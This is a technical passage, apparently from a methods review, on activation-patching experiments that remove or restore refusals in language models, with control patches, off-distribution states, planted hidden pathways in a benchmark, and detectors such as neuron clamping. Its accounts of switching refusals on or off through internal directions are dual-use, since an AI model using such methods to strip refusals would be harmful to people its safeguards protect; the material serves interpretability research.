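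Kwon infers that each position needs a minimum patching strength, because halving the strength at every position removed the effect. The total strength over the first half of the positions explains the table better. Refusal came back in 41% to 48% of cases when that total was about 11 or more, and in 0% to 6% when it was about 5.5 or less. A minimum of 1 at each position wouldn't explain why patching every other position at strength 1 failed.

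An earlier version of this test confounded position with dose because its patch over the whole response included the forced opening, while its patches over each half did not. Kwon reported the error and replaced the test with the one above.

The early window may not carry over to natural halts, because the effect depends on patching the forced opening and a naturally halted generation has no forced tokens. In a follow-up with 60 prompts, the direction restored refusal in 57% of cases when the patch covered the forced opening and the early generated tokens, but in at most 3% when it covered generated tokens alone.

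The window is also short. If Kwon scored only the 18 generated tokens, the model had at most 11 tokens left to refuse in after a patch in the second half. The late refusals that Howard and colleagues found began a median of 22 tokens into the response, so late positions could matter more for natural halts than they did in Kwon's experiment.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 also weakened the effect, reducing the share of restored refusals from 50% to 21%. Experiments on halted and continued runs normally use sampling, so they may find smaller effects than tests that always take the most probable token.

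#### Transferring the whole difference

Kwon got a stronger effect from the full difference between refusing and complying. The transferred vector is

$$d = \bar h_{\text{refusing}} - \bar h_{\text{complying}},$$

where each average covers the early generated tokens, without the forced opening in the first case and with it in the second. Kwon computed $d$ on 260 prompts and tested it on 100 others. Adding it restored refusal in 74% of cases over the first half, 78% over the whole response and 13% at the onset alone. A random vector of the same size restored none. In Phi-3-mini, the figures were 69%, 71% and 4%, against 2% for a random vector. The transfer raised refusals of benign requests only from 12% to 18%.

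Kwon writes that this transfer passes the control that the full-state patch failed, but the two controls differ. The full-state patch was compared with a state from benign prompts, whereas the transfer was compared only with a random vector. A closer test would compute the same difference from benign prompts, with and without the forced opening, and add that instead.

The refusing runs had also begun their refusals in those early tokens. The vector may therefore contain the start of an apology, which is the same problem as copying the state of "Sorry" in the third jam pair.

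Kwon also ran a test that matched disturbances by the amount of attention removed rather than by vector length. Cutting the attention from early response tokens to the forced opening restored refusal in 24% of cases, while removing the same amount of attention from other prompt tokens restored it in 1%. Cutting the attention did not restore refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, so the effect may not hold in larger models.

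### Restoring a refusal can take more positions than removing it

*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* suggests that removing a refusal and restoring it require patching different numbers of positions. It compares runs in which a model answers a multiple-choice question with runs in which an instruction tells it to withhold the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a one-position patch could remove the refusal but not restore it. Widening the restoring patch to three positions raised the refusal rate from 0% to 84% at the best layer tested. The two added positions hold template tokens that open the model's turn, so the added effect came from boundary tokens, not from words in the instruction.

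Adding a fourth position reversed the gain. The refusal rate went back to 0%, and the model answered every question correctly. The paper didn't test enough combinations of positions to explain this, but the result shows that wider patches don't always work better.

Length alone can't explain the asymmetry, even though an answer is one letter and a refusal takes several tokens. When the study replaced the refusal with an instruction to give the wrong option in a full sentence, patching one position restored that sentence every time.

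The layer also mattered. On 66 free-form harmful requests, the patch towards refusal succeeded in 45% of cases at layer 16, 2% at layer 22 and none at layer 26. In the larger Qwen models, single-position patches didn't change the written response in either direction.

If natural halts behave the same way, an experimenter who copies one state from the halted jam run into the continued run and sees no effect should also try a few neighbouring positions and some earlier layers. When copying from the continued run into the halted run, one position may be enough to keep the recipe going.

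### Choosing control patches

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) has the closest published design to a comparison of halted and continued generations, though it studies factual errors. Akarlar sampled Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times on each of 61 prompts, and 27 of the prompts each produced at least two correct and two false completions. Akarlar then copied a state from one run into another just after the first generated token and let the model continue.

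| State copied into a false run | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Correct run, same prompt | 33.3% |
| Correct run, different prompt | 12.5% |
| Another false run, same prompt | 12.5% |
| None (new samples) | 10.4% |

The results show the hoped-for pattern, but the evidence is weak. The 33.3% rate is from the best of 28 layers, with 24 trials at each, and the average over all layers was 16.0%. If the true rate were 16% at every layer, the best of 28 would reach 33.3% about half the time by chance. The comparison with the controls is also unfair because they were not searched over layers in the same way.

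Akarlar also reports that patching four steps instead of one raised the success rate at layer 20 from 12.5% to 33.3%. But in another test, the one-step patch at that layer succeeded in 29.2% of trials, so most of the apparent benefit of patching more steps may be noise.

In the opposite direction, copying a state from a false run into a correct one produced a false completion in 87.5% of trials at the best layer. Akarlar concludes that the model falls into errors more easily than it recovers from them, but ran control patches only in the correcting direction. The model seldom answers these prompts correctly without a patch, so replacing a correct run's state with almost anything might produce an error. Copying in a state from another correct run would show how often that happens. Halts raise the same issue. The model continues more often than it halts, so a patch that ends a halt could seem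 effective just because it returns the model to its usual behaviour.

#### A donor with the same outcome

To test whether a halted run's state causes a halt, the experimenter should also copy a state from one continued run into another as a control. If the control patch leads to halts as often as the patch from the halted run, replacing the state is enough to cause the halt, and it doesn't matter whether the donor run halted.

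The donor's outcome has to be its halt rate on resampling rather than the result of a single run. In the third jam pair, a run that opens with "Here is the recipe you asked for." and then continues would be useless as a control, because its state at the full stop is the same as in a run that halts. A better donor has a different opening after which the model seldom halts.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) applies the same principle to a transformer whose task depends on three variables, $N$, $B$ and $D$. Copying keys and values from the token position thought to carry $D$ transferred the donor's behaviour when the donor differed in $D$, but not when it differed in $N$ or $B$, so a difference between the two inputs was not enough by itself to cause the transfer.

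#### A donor from an unrelated request

Patching from a halted donor with a different request tests how specific the copied information is. If patches from a refusal to give a plum jam recipe and from a refusal on another topic both stop the recipe, the copied state probably carries a general tendency to refuse or stop. If only the patch from the plum jam refusal works, the effect depends on the content of the request.

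Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, patched between prompts of different length and, as a control, included pairs of prompts with no tokens in common. Models had to continue patterns such as ABA. Wessel copied the outputs of selected attention heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one, matching positions by role. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 60% to 83% whether or not the prompts shared tokens. In Gemma 2-2B, it rose from 17% to 71% with shared tokens and to 54% without. The heads therefore carried the rule largely independently of the specific tokens, though less so in Gemma.

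The unrelated donor can also control for the next word, if it predicts the same one as the original donor. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025, *Can you map it to English?*) took multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in English but not in Italian, and copied the state from the English run into the Italian run. The control donor was an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. At layer 14 and the second-to-last token, patching from the matching question corrected 68.9% of the errors. Of those percentage points, 41.2 required the matching question and the other 27.7 could come from the letter alone. For a halt, the unrelated donor should likewise make "Sorry" about as probable as the original donor does.

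One unrelated donor may be unusual, so it helps to use many. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* tested 50 sets of states from other items in each model, and the matching item beat the best of the 50 every time. If the matching item were no different from the others, the chance of this happening in a given model would be about 1 in 51.

#### A random vector of equal size

A random-vector control shows how often disturbance alone causes a halt. This control is easy to pass when the outcome is a correct answer, because a damaged model seldom gives the right token. In one of Wessel's tests, adding a random vector lowered accuracy from 11% to 0.5%. But damage can cause a model to break off a recipe, so random vectors are a harder test when the outcome is a halt.

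"Equal size" can mean two things. Suppose the donor's and recipient's states both have length $L$ and a cosine similarity of 0.9. Replacing one with the other moves the state by

$$L\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.45\,L.$$

Replacing the recipient's state with a random vector of length $L$ moves it by about $1.41\,L$, three times as far as the real patch does. The control should therefore add a random vector of length $\|\delta_r\|$ to the recipient's state. The model might still never produce the resulting state on ordinary text, and distance-based tests address this problem.

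A partly random vector gives more information than a fully random one. For a donor state $s$ with unit direction $\hat s$, and a random unit vector $\hat e$ perpendicular to it, the experimenter can use

$$s' = \|s\|\left(c\,\hat s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\hat e\right),$$

which has the same length as $s$ and a cosine similarity of $c$ to it. Mehrafarin and colleagues did this with the chain-of-thought patches that had worked in LLaMA. Between the original states and the fully random ones described earlier, the success rate was 82.5% at $c = 0.75$, 67% at 0.5 and 33.3% at 0.25. So the effect needed the donor's direction, but not very precisely.

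#### The right donor at the wrong position

If patching in the halted run's state works equally well anywhere in the recipe, the experiment gives no reason to prefer one alignment map over another. LOCA's success with randomly matched instruction tokens suggests this can happen. In contrast, position mattered in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026), which writes a compressed prompt into a model as a vector near a placeholder token. Accuracy fell as the patch moved away from the placeholder in either direction.

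In the third jam pair, the experimenter could copy the state of the halted run's full stop onto "plum" at position 15 and let the model recompute positions 16 and 17. The patch's strength needs checking, because a full stop's state may differ more from the state of "plum" than from that of another full stop. A patch at an earlier position can also affect more tokens, so it helps to test wrong positions on both sides of the right one.

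#### Reading the controls together

Suppose 10% of continuations halt after the continued run's first full stop, and copying the halted run's state there raises this to 60%. The controls could come out in several ways, such as these invented ones:

| Patch | A general refusal signal | Information about this request | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted run, same request | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Continued run, same request | 12% | 11% | 55% |
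| Halted run, unrelated request | 56% | 14% | 58% |
| Random vector of equal size | 11% | 13% | 52% |
| Halted run's state at position 15 | 20% | 15% | 57% |

Without the controls, all three columns would look the same.

The experimenter should compare the tested patch directly with each control. In Akarlar's experiment, the matching donor did significantly better than no patch ($p = 0.025$), but its advantage over a donor from another prompt fell just short of significance ($p = 0.056$). An experiment needs about 63 trials per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 33.3% versus 12.5%. Akarlar ran 24 for the matching donor.

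## Detecting patched states that the model would not produce

Control patches test whether a disturbance of a given size is enough to stop a recipe. They can't rule out that the tested patch stops it through a mechanism that plays no part in natural halts. This can happen when a patch creates an off-distribution state, meaning an internal state or combination of states that the model would not produce on ordinary text. Later layers may then react in a way they never do otherwise, and that reaction may stop the recipe.

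### Unnatural vectors and unnatural surroundings

A patched state can be off-distribution in two ways. It may be a vector that no ordinary text would produce at that layer, or one that ordinary text would produce but that the model would never compute after these tokens at this index.

If the experimenter copies a full state from a real run to the same layer, the patch avoids the first fault, because the model did compute that vector. The third jam pair shows that such a patch can still have the second fault. In the halted run, the full stop comes after "you asked for", but the patch puts its state after "for plum jam", whose keys and values are still in the cache.

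A vector from a natural run can have unnatural effects when it is patched into the wrong position. Suppose that on ordinary text, a number $x$ at the last word of a sentence and a number $y$ at its full stop are both 1 when the model is about to refuse and both 0 otherwise. Copying a 1 to the full stop alone gives $x=0$ and $y=1$, a pair that never occurs on ordinary text, although each value is common. Suppose also that a later unit computes $\text{ReLU}(y - x - 0.5)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This unit outputs 0 on all ordinary text and 0.5 in the patched run. If that output favours "Sorry", the patch stops the recipe through a unit that outputs 0 in every natural halt.

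Averaging or scaling states risks both faults, since the model may never have computed the resulting vector. Kwon's averaged end-of-prompt state carried both risks, and it worked equally well when it came from benign prompts.

The experimenter can measure how much a patch's effect depends on its surroundings. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, do this for attention heads, but the calculation also works for a token position. Let $Y(s,c)$ be the halt rate with state $s$ at the patched position and surroundings $c$, where each comes from the halted run (H) or the continued run (C). The interaction is

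$$\text{INT} = Y(H,H) - Y(H,C) - Y(C,H) + Y(C,C).$$

Suppose the halted run's prefix leads to a halt 85% of the time and the continued run's prefix 10%. Copying the halted state into the continued run raises its halt rate to 60%, and copying the continued state into the halted run lowers its halt rate to 80%. The interaction is 85 − 60 − 80 + 10 = −45 points because the patch has an effect of 50 points in one direction and 5 in the other, as with the OR gate described earlier.

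Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can't exceed the size of the change in the patched state multiplied by the size of the change in its surroundings and by the greatest curvature of the outcome measure over the states involved. The interaction is therefore small when the runs are closely matched. In GPT-2 small, the two patching directions ranked attention heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. With less similar prompts the correlation was about 0.51, and in larger models it fell as low as 0.10. Halted and continued runs differ by more than one word, so a result from one recipient may not hold for another. A large interaction doesn't prove that the patched run is off-distribution, because an AND gate also produces one.

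### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured divergence, which is how far common interventions move states away from natural ones. Their main measure is the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that one set of states must move to become the other. If the natural states are 0 and 2 and the patched states are 1 and 5, the pairing with the least total movement moves them by 1 and 3, so the distance is the average, 2. As a baseline, they computed the distance between two sets of natural states.

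Three methods exceeded the baseline:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average states of two conditions.
- **Sparse autoencoder reconstruction** replaces a state with an approximation built from learned features.
- **Boundless DAS** is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions so that swapping states along them produces a chosen answer.

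All three construct new vectors. Copying a whole state from a real run was not among the methods tested.

Direction patches also create new vectors, because they combine part of the donor's state with the rest of the recipient's. Grant and colleagues prove that the combined state can fall outside the natural range even when both original states are natural. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes contain every such combination of their points.

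A patched state's divergence from the states the model naturally produces is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, when a layer multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, adding any vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ leaves the result unchanged. Divergence is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but can affect the output when active.

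Grant and colleagues give a small example of a hidden pathway. A network takes four numbers and computes three units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

If their sum is positive, the network chooses class A. Each class has two natural states. The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it should turn a class-B state into class A.

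| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

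Both patched states count as class A, but the first does so only because of $u_3$, which is zero on every natural state. The second does so because of $u_1$, like the first natural A state. The same patching method can therefore work through a naturally active component on one input and a naturally inactive one on another.

The last row, which follows from the same formulas, is the average of the two class-A states. Its sum is zero, so the network no longer treats it as class A. Averaging the states of several halted runs could remove the signal in the same way, even if each state causes a halt by itself.

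A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value. For the first patched state in the table, the network still chooses A at a context value of 0.7 but switches to C at 0.8. Without the patch, it would never choose C at 0.8. A patch that seems harmless in one recipe could likewise change the response in another, so the experimenter should test several recipients.

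#### Training interventions to stay natural

Their proposed remedy applies to interventions that involve training, such as DAS. Suppose an intervention should set one variable to $u$ and leave another at $w$. They find natural states in which the variables have those values and average them to get a target, $h_{CL}$. They then add a penalty for distance from the target, the Counterfactual Latent loss:

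$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}),$$

where $\hat h$ is the state after the intervention. With a small weight on this penalty, Boundless DAS kept its accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter model while divergence fell. In a synthetic task, training on a modified version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way.

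Grant and colleagues note that reducing divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The penalty is also no use in a plain full-state patch, because such a patch has nothing to train. Its target is an average, which can itself be unnatural, as the table shows.

### A benchmark with known hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches worked through the wrong mechanism, so there is no way to score a detector. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) solved this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its benchmark has 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions. The model chooses between a singular and a plural verb in one task, and between "he" and "she" in the other.

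Each planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u^{\top}\tilde x - b),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the normalised input to one MLP at the final token and $u$ is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u^{\top}\tilde x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of those prompts, and the model's decisions don't change. An intervention that pushes the input past the threshold activates it. The pathways come in four families:

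| Family | What the planted units drive | Can one neuron's activity reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | the output, directly | yes |
| Hijack | one existing neuron | yes |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | yes |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | no, only the combination is unnatural |

Liu and Chen run each intervention twice, once with the pathways on and once with them off. They label it a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer only when the pathways are on.

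#### Distances at the patched position

Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Suppose a detector ranks states by their distance from the natural states, and two wrong-mechanism successes lie at distances 2 and 5, and two genuine ones at 3 and 6. The wrong-mechanism success is farther away in only one of the four pairs (5 and 3), so distance has an AUROC of 0.25, which is worse than guessing.

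Similar results were common in the benchmark. The table shows the range of average scores across models and tasks for successful interventions only.

| Detector | Silent, hijack, distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
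| Distance of later activity from natural activity | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Clamping each neuron to its range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Local projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Local-PCA distance measures how far a state lies from a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much the natural states vary in each direction. Grant and colleagues take the part of the patched state that lies off the fitted surface, add it to other natural states, and check whether the model's outputs change.

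The first two distances never exceeded 0.62 and stayed below 0.5 on the pronoun task in every model. Wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to the natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

Across all interventions, including those that failed, the same two distances scored 0.53 to 0.84 at finding cases in which a pathway supplied more than half of the decision margin. An unusual state is therefore somewhat more likely to activate a hidden pathway. But among patches that worked, a patched state's distance from natural states doesn't reliably separate the two kinds of success.

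#### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines the computation after the patch:

1. Collect natural runs that give the same answer as the patched run.
2. For every MLP neuron in the later layers at the final token, record the range from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile.
3. Rerun the patched computation layer by layer, and move any neuron outside its range to the nearest end of it.
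4. Measure how much of the preference for the chosen answer disappears.

If $M$ is the logit margin of the chosen answer in the patched run and $M_{\text{clamped}}$ the margin for the same answer after clamping, the score is

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\; M - M_{\text{clamped}})}{\text{median natural margin}}.$$

Suppose a patch makes the model prefer "Sorry" to "Wash" by 3 logits, and the median natural margin is 4. If clamping reduces the preference to 2.8, the score is (3 − 2.8)/4 = 0.05, and the halt hardly depends on unusual activity. If clamping reduces it to −2, the score is (3 − (−2))/4 = 1.25, and the patch's effect depended on neurons being outside their natural range.

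Clamping each neuron scored at least 0.82 for the three families that a single neuron can reveal. Liu and Chen treat those families as a sanity check because clamping a silent unit to zero is nearly the same as switching off the pathway. When they reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU, several AUROCs among successes changed by up to 0.21.

The in-range family is the harder case. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 5 on natural text but are always equal. A patched run with values 0 and 5 is unnatural, but clamping does nothing because neither neuron is out of range. Projecting the activity onto a surface fitted through nearby natural activity would change both values to 2.5. Across the three larger models, clamping scored 0.39 to 0.70 on this family. Projection raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but it reached only 0.48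 on the pronoun task in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

This gap matters for full-state patches because a natural state placed among the wrong tokens can put the neurons that read it into an unnatural combination of values, as in the example with $x$ and $y$. If each neuron stays in range, clamping won't detect the combination.

### Interventions in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways and counted successes with a score above 1. Full-state patching produced none in any model or task. The share was at most 0.8% for mean-difference patching and DAS.

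The exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. It excluded the ordinary DAS direction and the one or four directions along which the states vary most, so training had to find another way to change the answer. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes scored above 1 in one setting and 47 of 155 in the other, all with interventions at the final token. On the pronoun task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. Liu and Chen call these high-scoring successes candidates, because without a planted pathway they can't confirm that the mechanism is wrong. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes from restricted DAS with one direction excluded scored above 1.

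Training an intervention seems to be the larger risk. When DAS was trained on planted models with one of the first three families present, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the pathways. An experimenter who trains a direction to make recipes halt could find a hidden pathway in the same way. On GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural later activity cut the share of successes that depended mainly on the pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. For restricted DAS, however, at least 92% of the remaining successes still did.

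The result for full-state patches is reassuring but has two limits. In the planted models, a score above 1 identified 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the first three families but at most 2.6% in the in-range family, so unnatural combinations would mostly go unnoticed. Also, the prompts in each pair differed in only one variable, such as singular or plural, so each state was copied into a context nearly identical to its own. The benchmark doesn't test copying a state into a less suitable context, such as from a refusal into a recipe.

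A cutoff of 1 can also miss weak successes. If a patch produces a margin of 1 and clamping changes it to −1, the decision flips, but the score is only 0.5 when the natural margin is 4. Reporting how many decisions flip would show these cases too.

### The Mahalanobis check in reward-lens

*reward-lens*, the library for reward models discussed earlier, has a built-in check for divergent patches. For each attention or MLP component, it computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the component's output on ordinary text. It then measures how far the patched output $a$ lies from the mean:

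$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

The software flags any patch with $D > 2$. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in reward, and harmless otherwise. The run's reliability score is 1 minus the share of components with pernicious patches, and the software issues a warning if the score is below 0.7. Nadaf reports no experiment that tests this check.

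The cutoff works for a single number but not for a long vector. For natural vectors with $d$ dimensions, the average of $D^2$ is $d$. One of the reward models in the study has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical natural output would have a $D$ of about 64, and the printed rule would flag nearly all of them. If the covariance is estimated from fewer than about 4,000 examples, its matrix also has no inverse without some adjustment, and the choice of adjustment changes every distance.

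The second rule treats a large effect as a sign of a problem, even though a patch that transfers the real cause of a behaviour should have a large effect. If nearly every patch is flagged, the reliability score mostly measures how many components have small effects, and a study that finds several strong causes gets a warning.

A better cutoff would not be enough to fix the check. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 among successes, depending on the model, task and pathway. Their version used 200 principal components plus a term for the remainder, so the figures don't apply exactly to *reward-lens*. But any distance computed only from the patched vector cannot detect that a natural vector is in the wrong surroundings. The check could still find coding errors and badly scaled vectors if its cutoff were based on the distances of held-out natural outputs.

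### Checking a patch between halted and continued runs

In the third jam pair, for example, the halted run's full stop at position 17 is the donor and the continued run's is the recipient. The experimenter can check the copied state, the computation after it and the text the model writes.

#### Natural states in the same role

The comparison set should contain states with the same role in the text. Here that means states from the same layer and the same full-stop token, at the end of a response's first sentence. A full stop's state copied onto "plum" would look natural in a mixed sample of all tokens but unusual among states of words in a recipe's name. The states should also come from texts of similar length. In its tests on a reasoning model, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) paired donors and recipients whose questions and reasoning were similar in length, using ten bins for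 each.

That study also compared its interventions on Gemma 3 27B with natural variation at the same tokens across 3,000 trials. The altered states had cosine similarities above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. The middle 90% of natural pairs had similarities of 0.997 to 1.000 and length ratios of 0.90 to 1.11. The study concludes that its interventions stayed within the natural range, but "above 0.99" doesn't establish this because it includes values such as 0.992, which are below that range. Natural states this similar probably share a large component, so subtracting their mean before computing the cosine would make the check more sensitive.

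Its comparison with a neighbouring token is more useful. Before patching, the states at the newline after the model's answer and at the next token both had a similarity of 0.999 to the clean state. Patching the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence signal, while patching the next token recovered none. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain the effect, but a hidden pathway that reads only from the newline still could.

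For the jam pair, the experimenter can measure the distance from the state at each held-out natural full stop to the comparison set, then compare the patched state's distance with these. An unmodified donor state should pass this check easily, so a failure suggests a wrong layer, a position error or an unsuitable role. The check matters most for averaged or scaled states.

#### Activity after the patch

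The clamping test needs two possible answers, which after the full stop can be "Sorry" and "Wash". The experimenter can record neuron ranges from natural runs that continue with "Sorry", then clamp the later layers at position 17 to those ranges. The published test covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss effects carried by attention. If the patched model writes "Wash" and halts a sentence later, the experimenter would have to clamp later positions as well, and nobody has validated that version.

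The natural runs have to come from many different prompts or openings. Resampling from one halted prefix doesn't help, because those runs all have identical states up to the full stop. Mid-response refusals are also rare, as Howard and colleagues found, so there may be too few to estimate a 99.9th percentile. Ranges from a small sample are too narrow, so clamping to them removes some normal activity. Applying the same clamps to held-out natural halts would show how much of the loss comes from removing normal activity. Planting a pathway in a copy of the model would show whether the test can detect one with the available data.

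If clamping removes the halt, the patch is still evidence that the copied state can stop the recipe, but it is no longer good evidence that natural halts depend on the same mechanism. Later layers can also compensate for the clamping, so the lost margin is only an estimate.

#### Incoherent continuations

The last check is to read what the patched model writes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that pushing states too far from natural ones leads to incoherent text. A reader who doesn't know which patch produced each response should separate clear refusals from broken sentences, repetition and recipes that end too soon, so that such text isn't counted as a halt.

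An automatic measure can help with large samples. Kwon divided the number of distinct tokens by the total number of tokens, and this ratio stayed around 0.97 to 0.99 in Qwen2.5-1.5B when the transferred difference restored refusal. But the ratio falls as normal text gets longer. In the first jam pair, the halted run's 8 tokens after the divergence point are all different, so its ratio is 1. The recipe is coherent, but only 28 of its 36 tokens are distinct, so its ratio is 0.78. Comparing only the first 8 tokens of each gives 1 for both.

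The measure also misses fluent nonsense, such as an apology for something the user never asked about. Fluent text doesn't prove that the mechanism is natural either, because every intervention that succeeded through the wrong mechanism in Liu and Chen's benchmark produced the answer the experimenter wanted.
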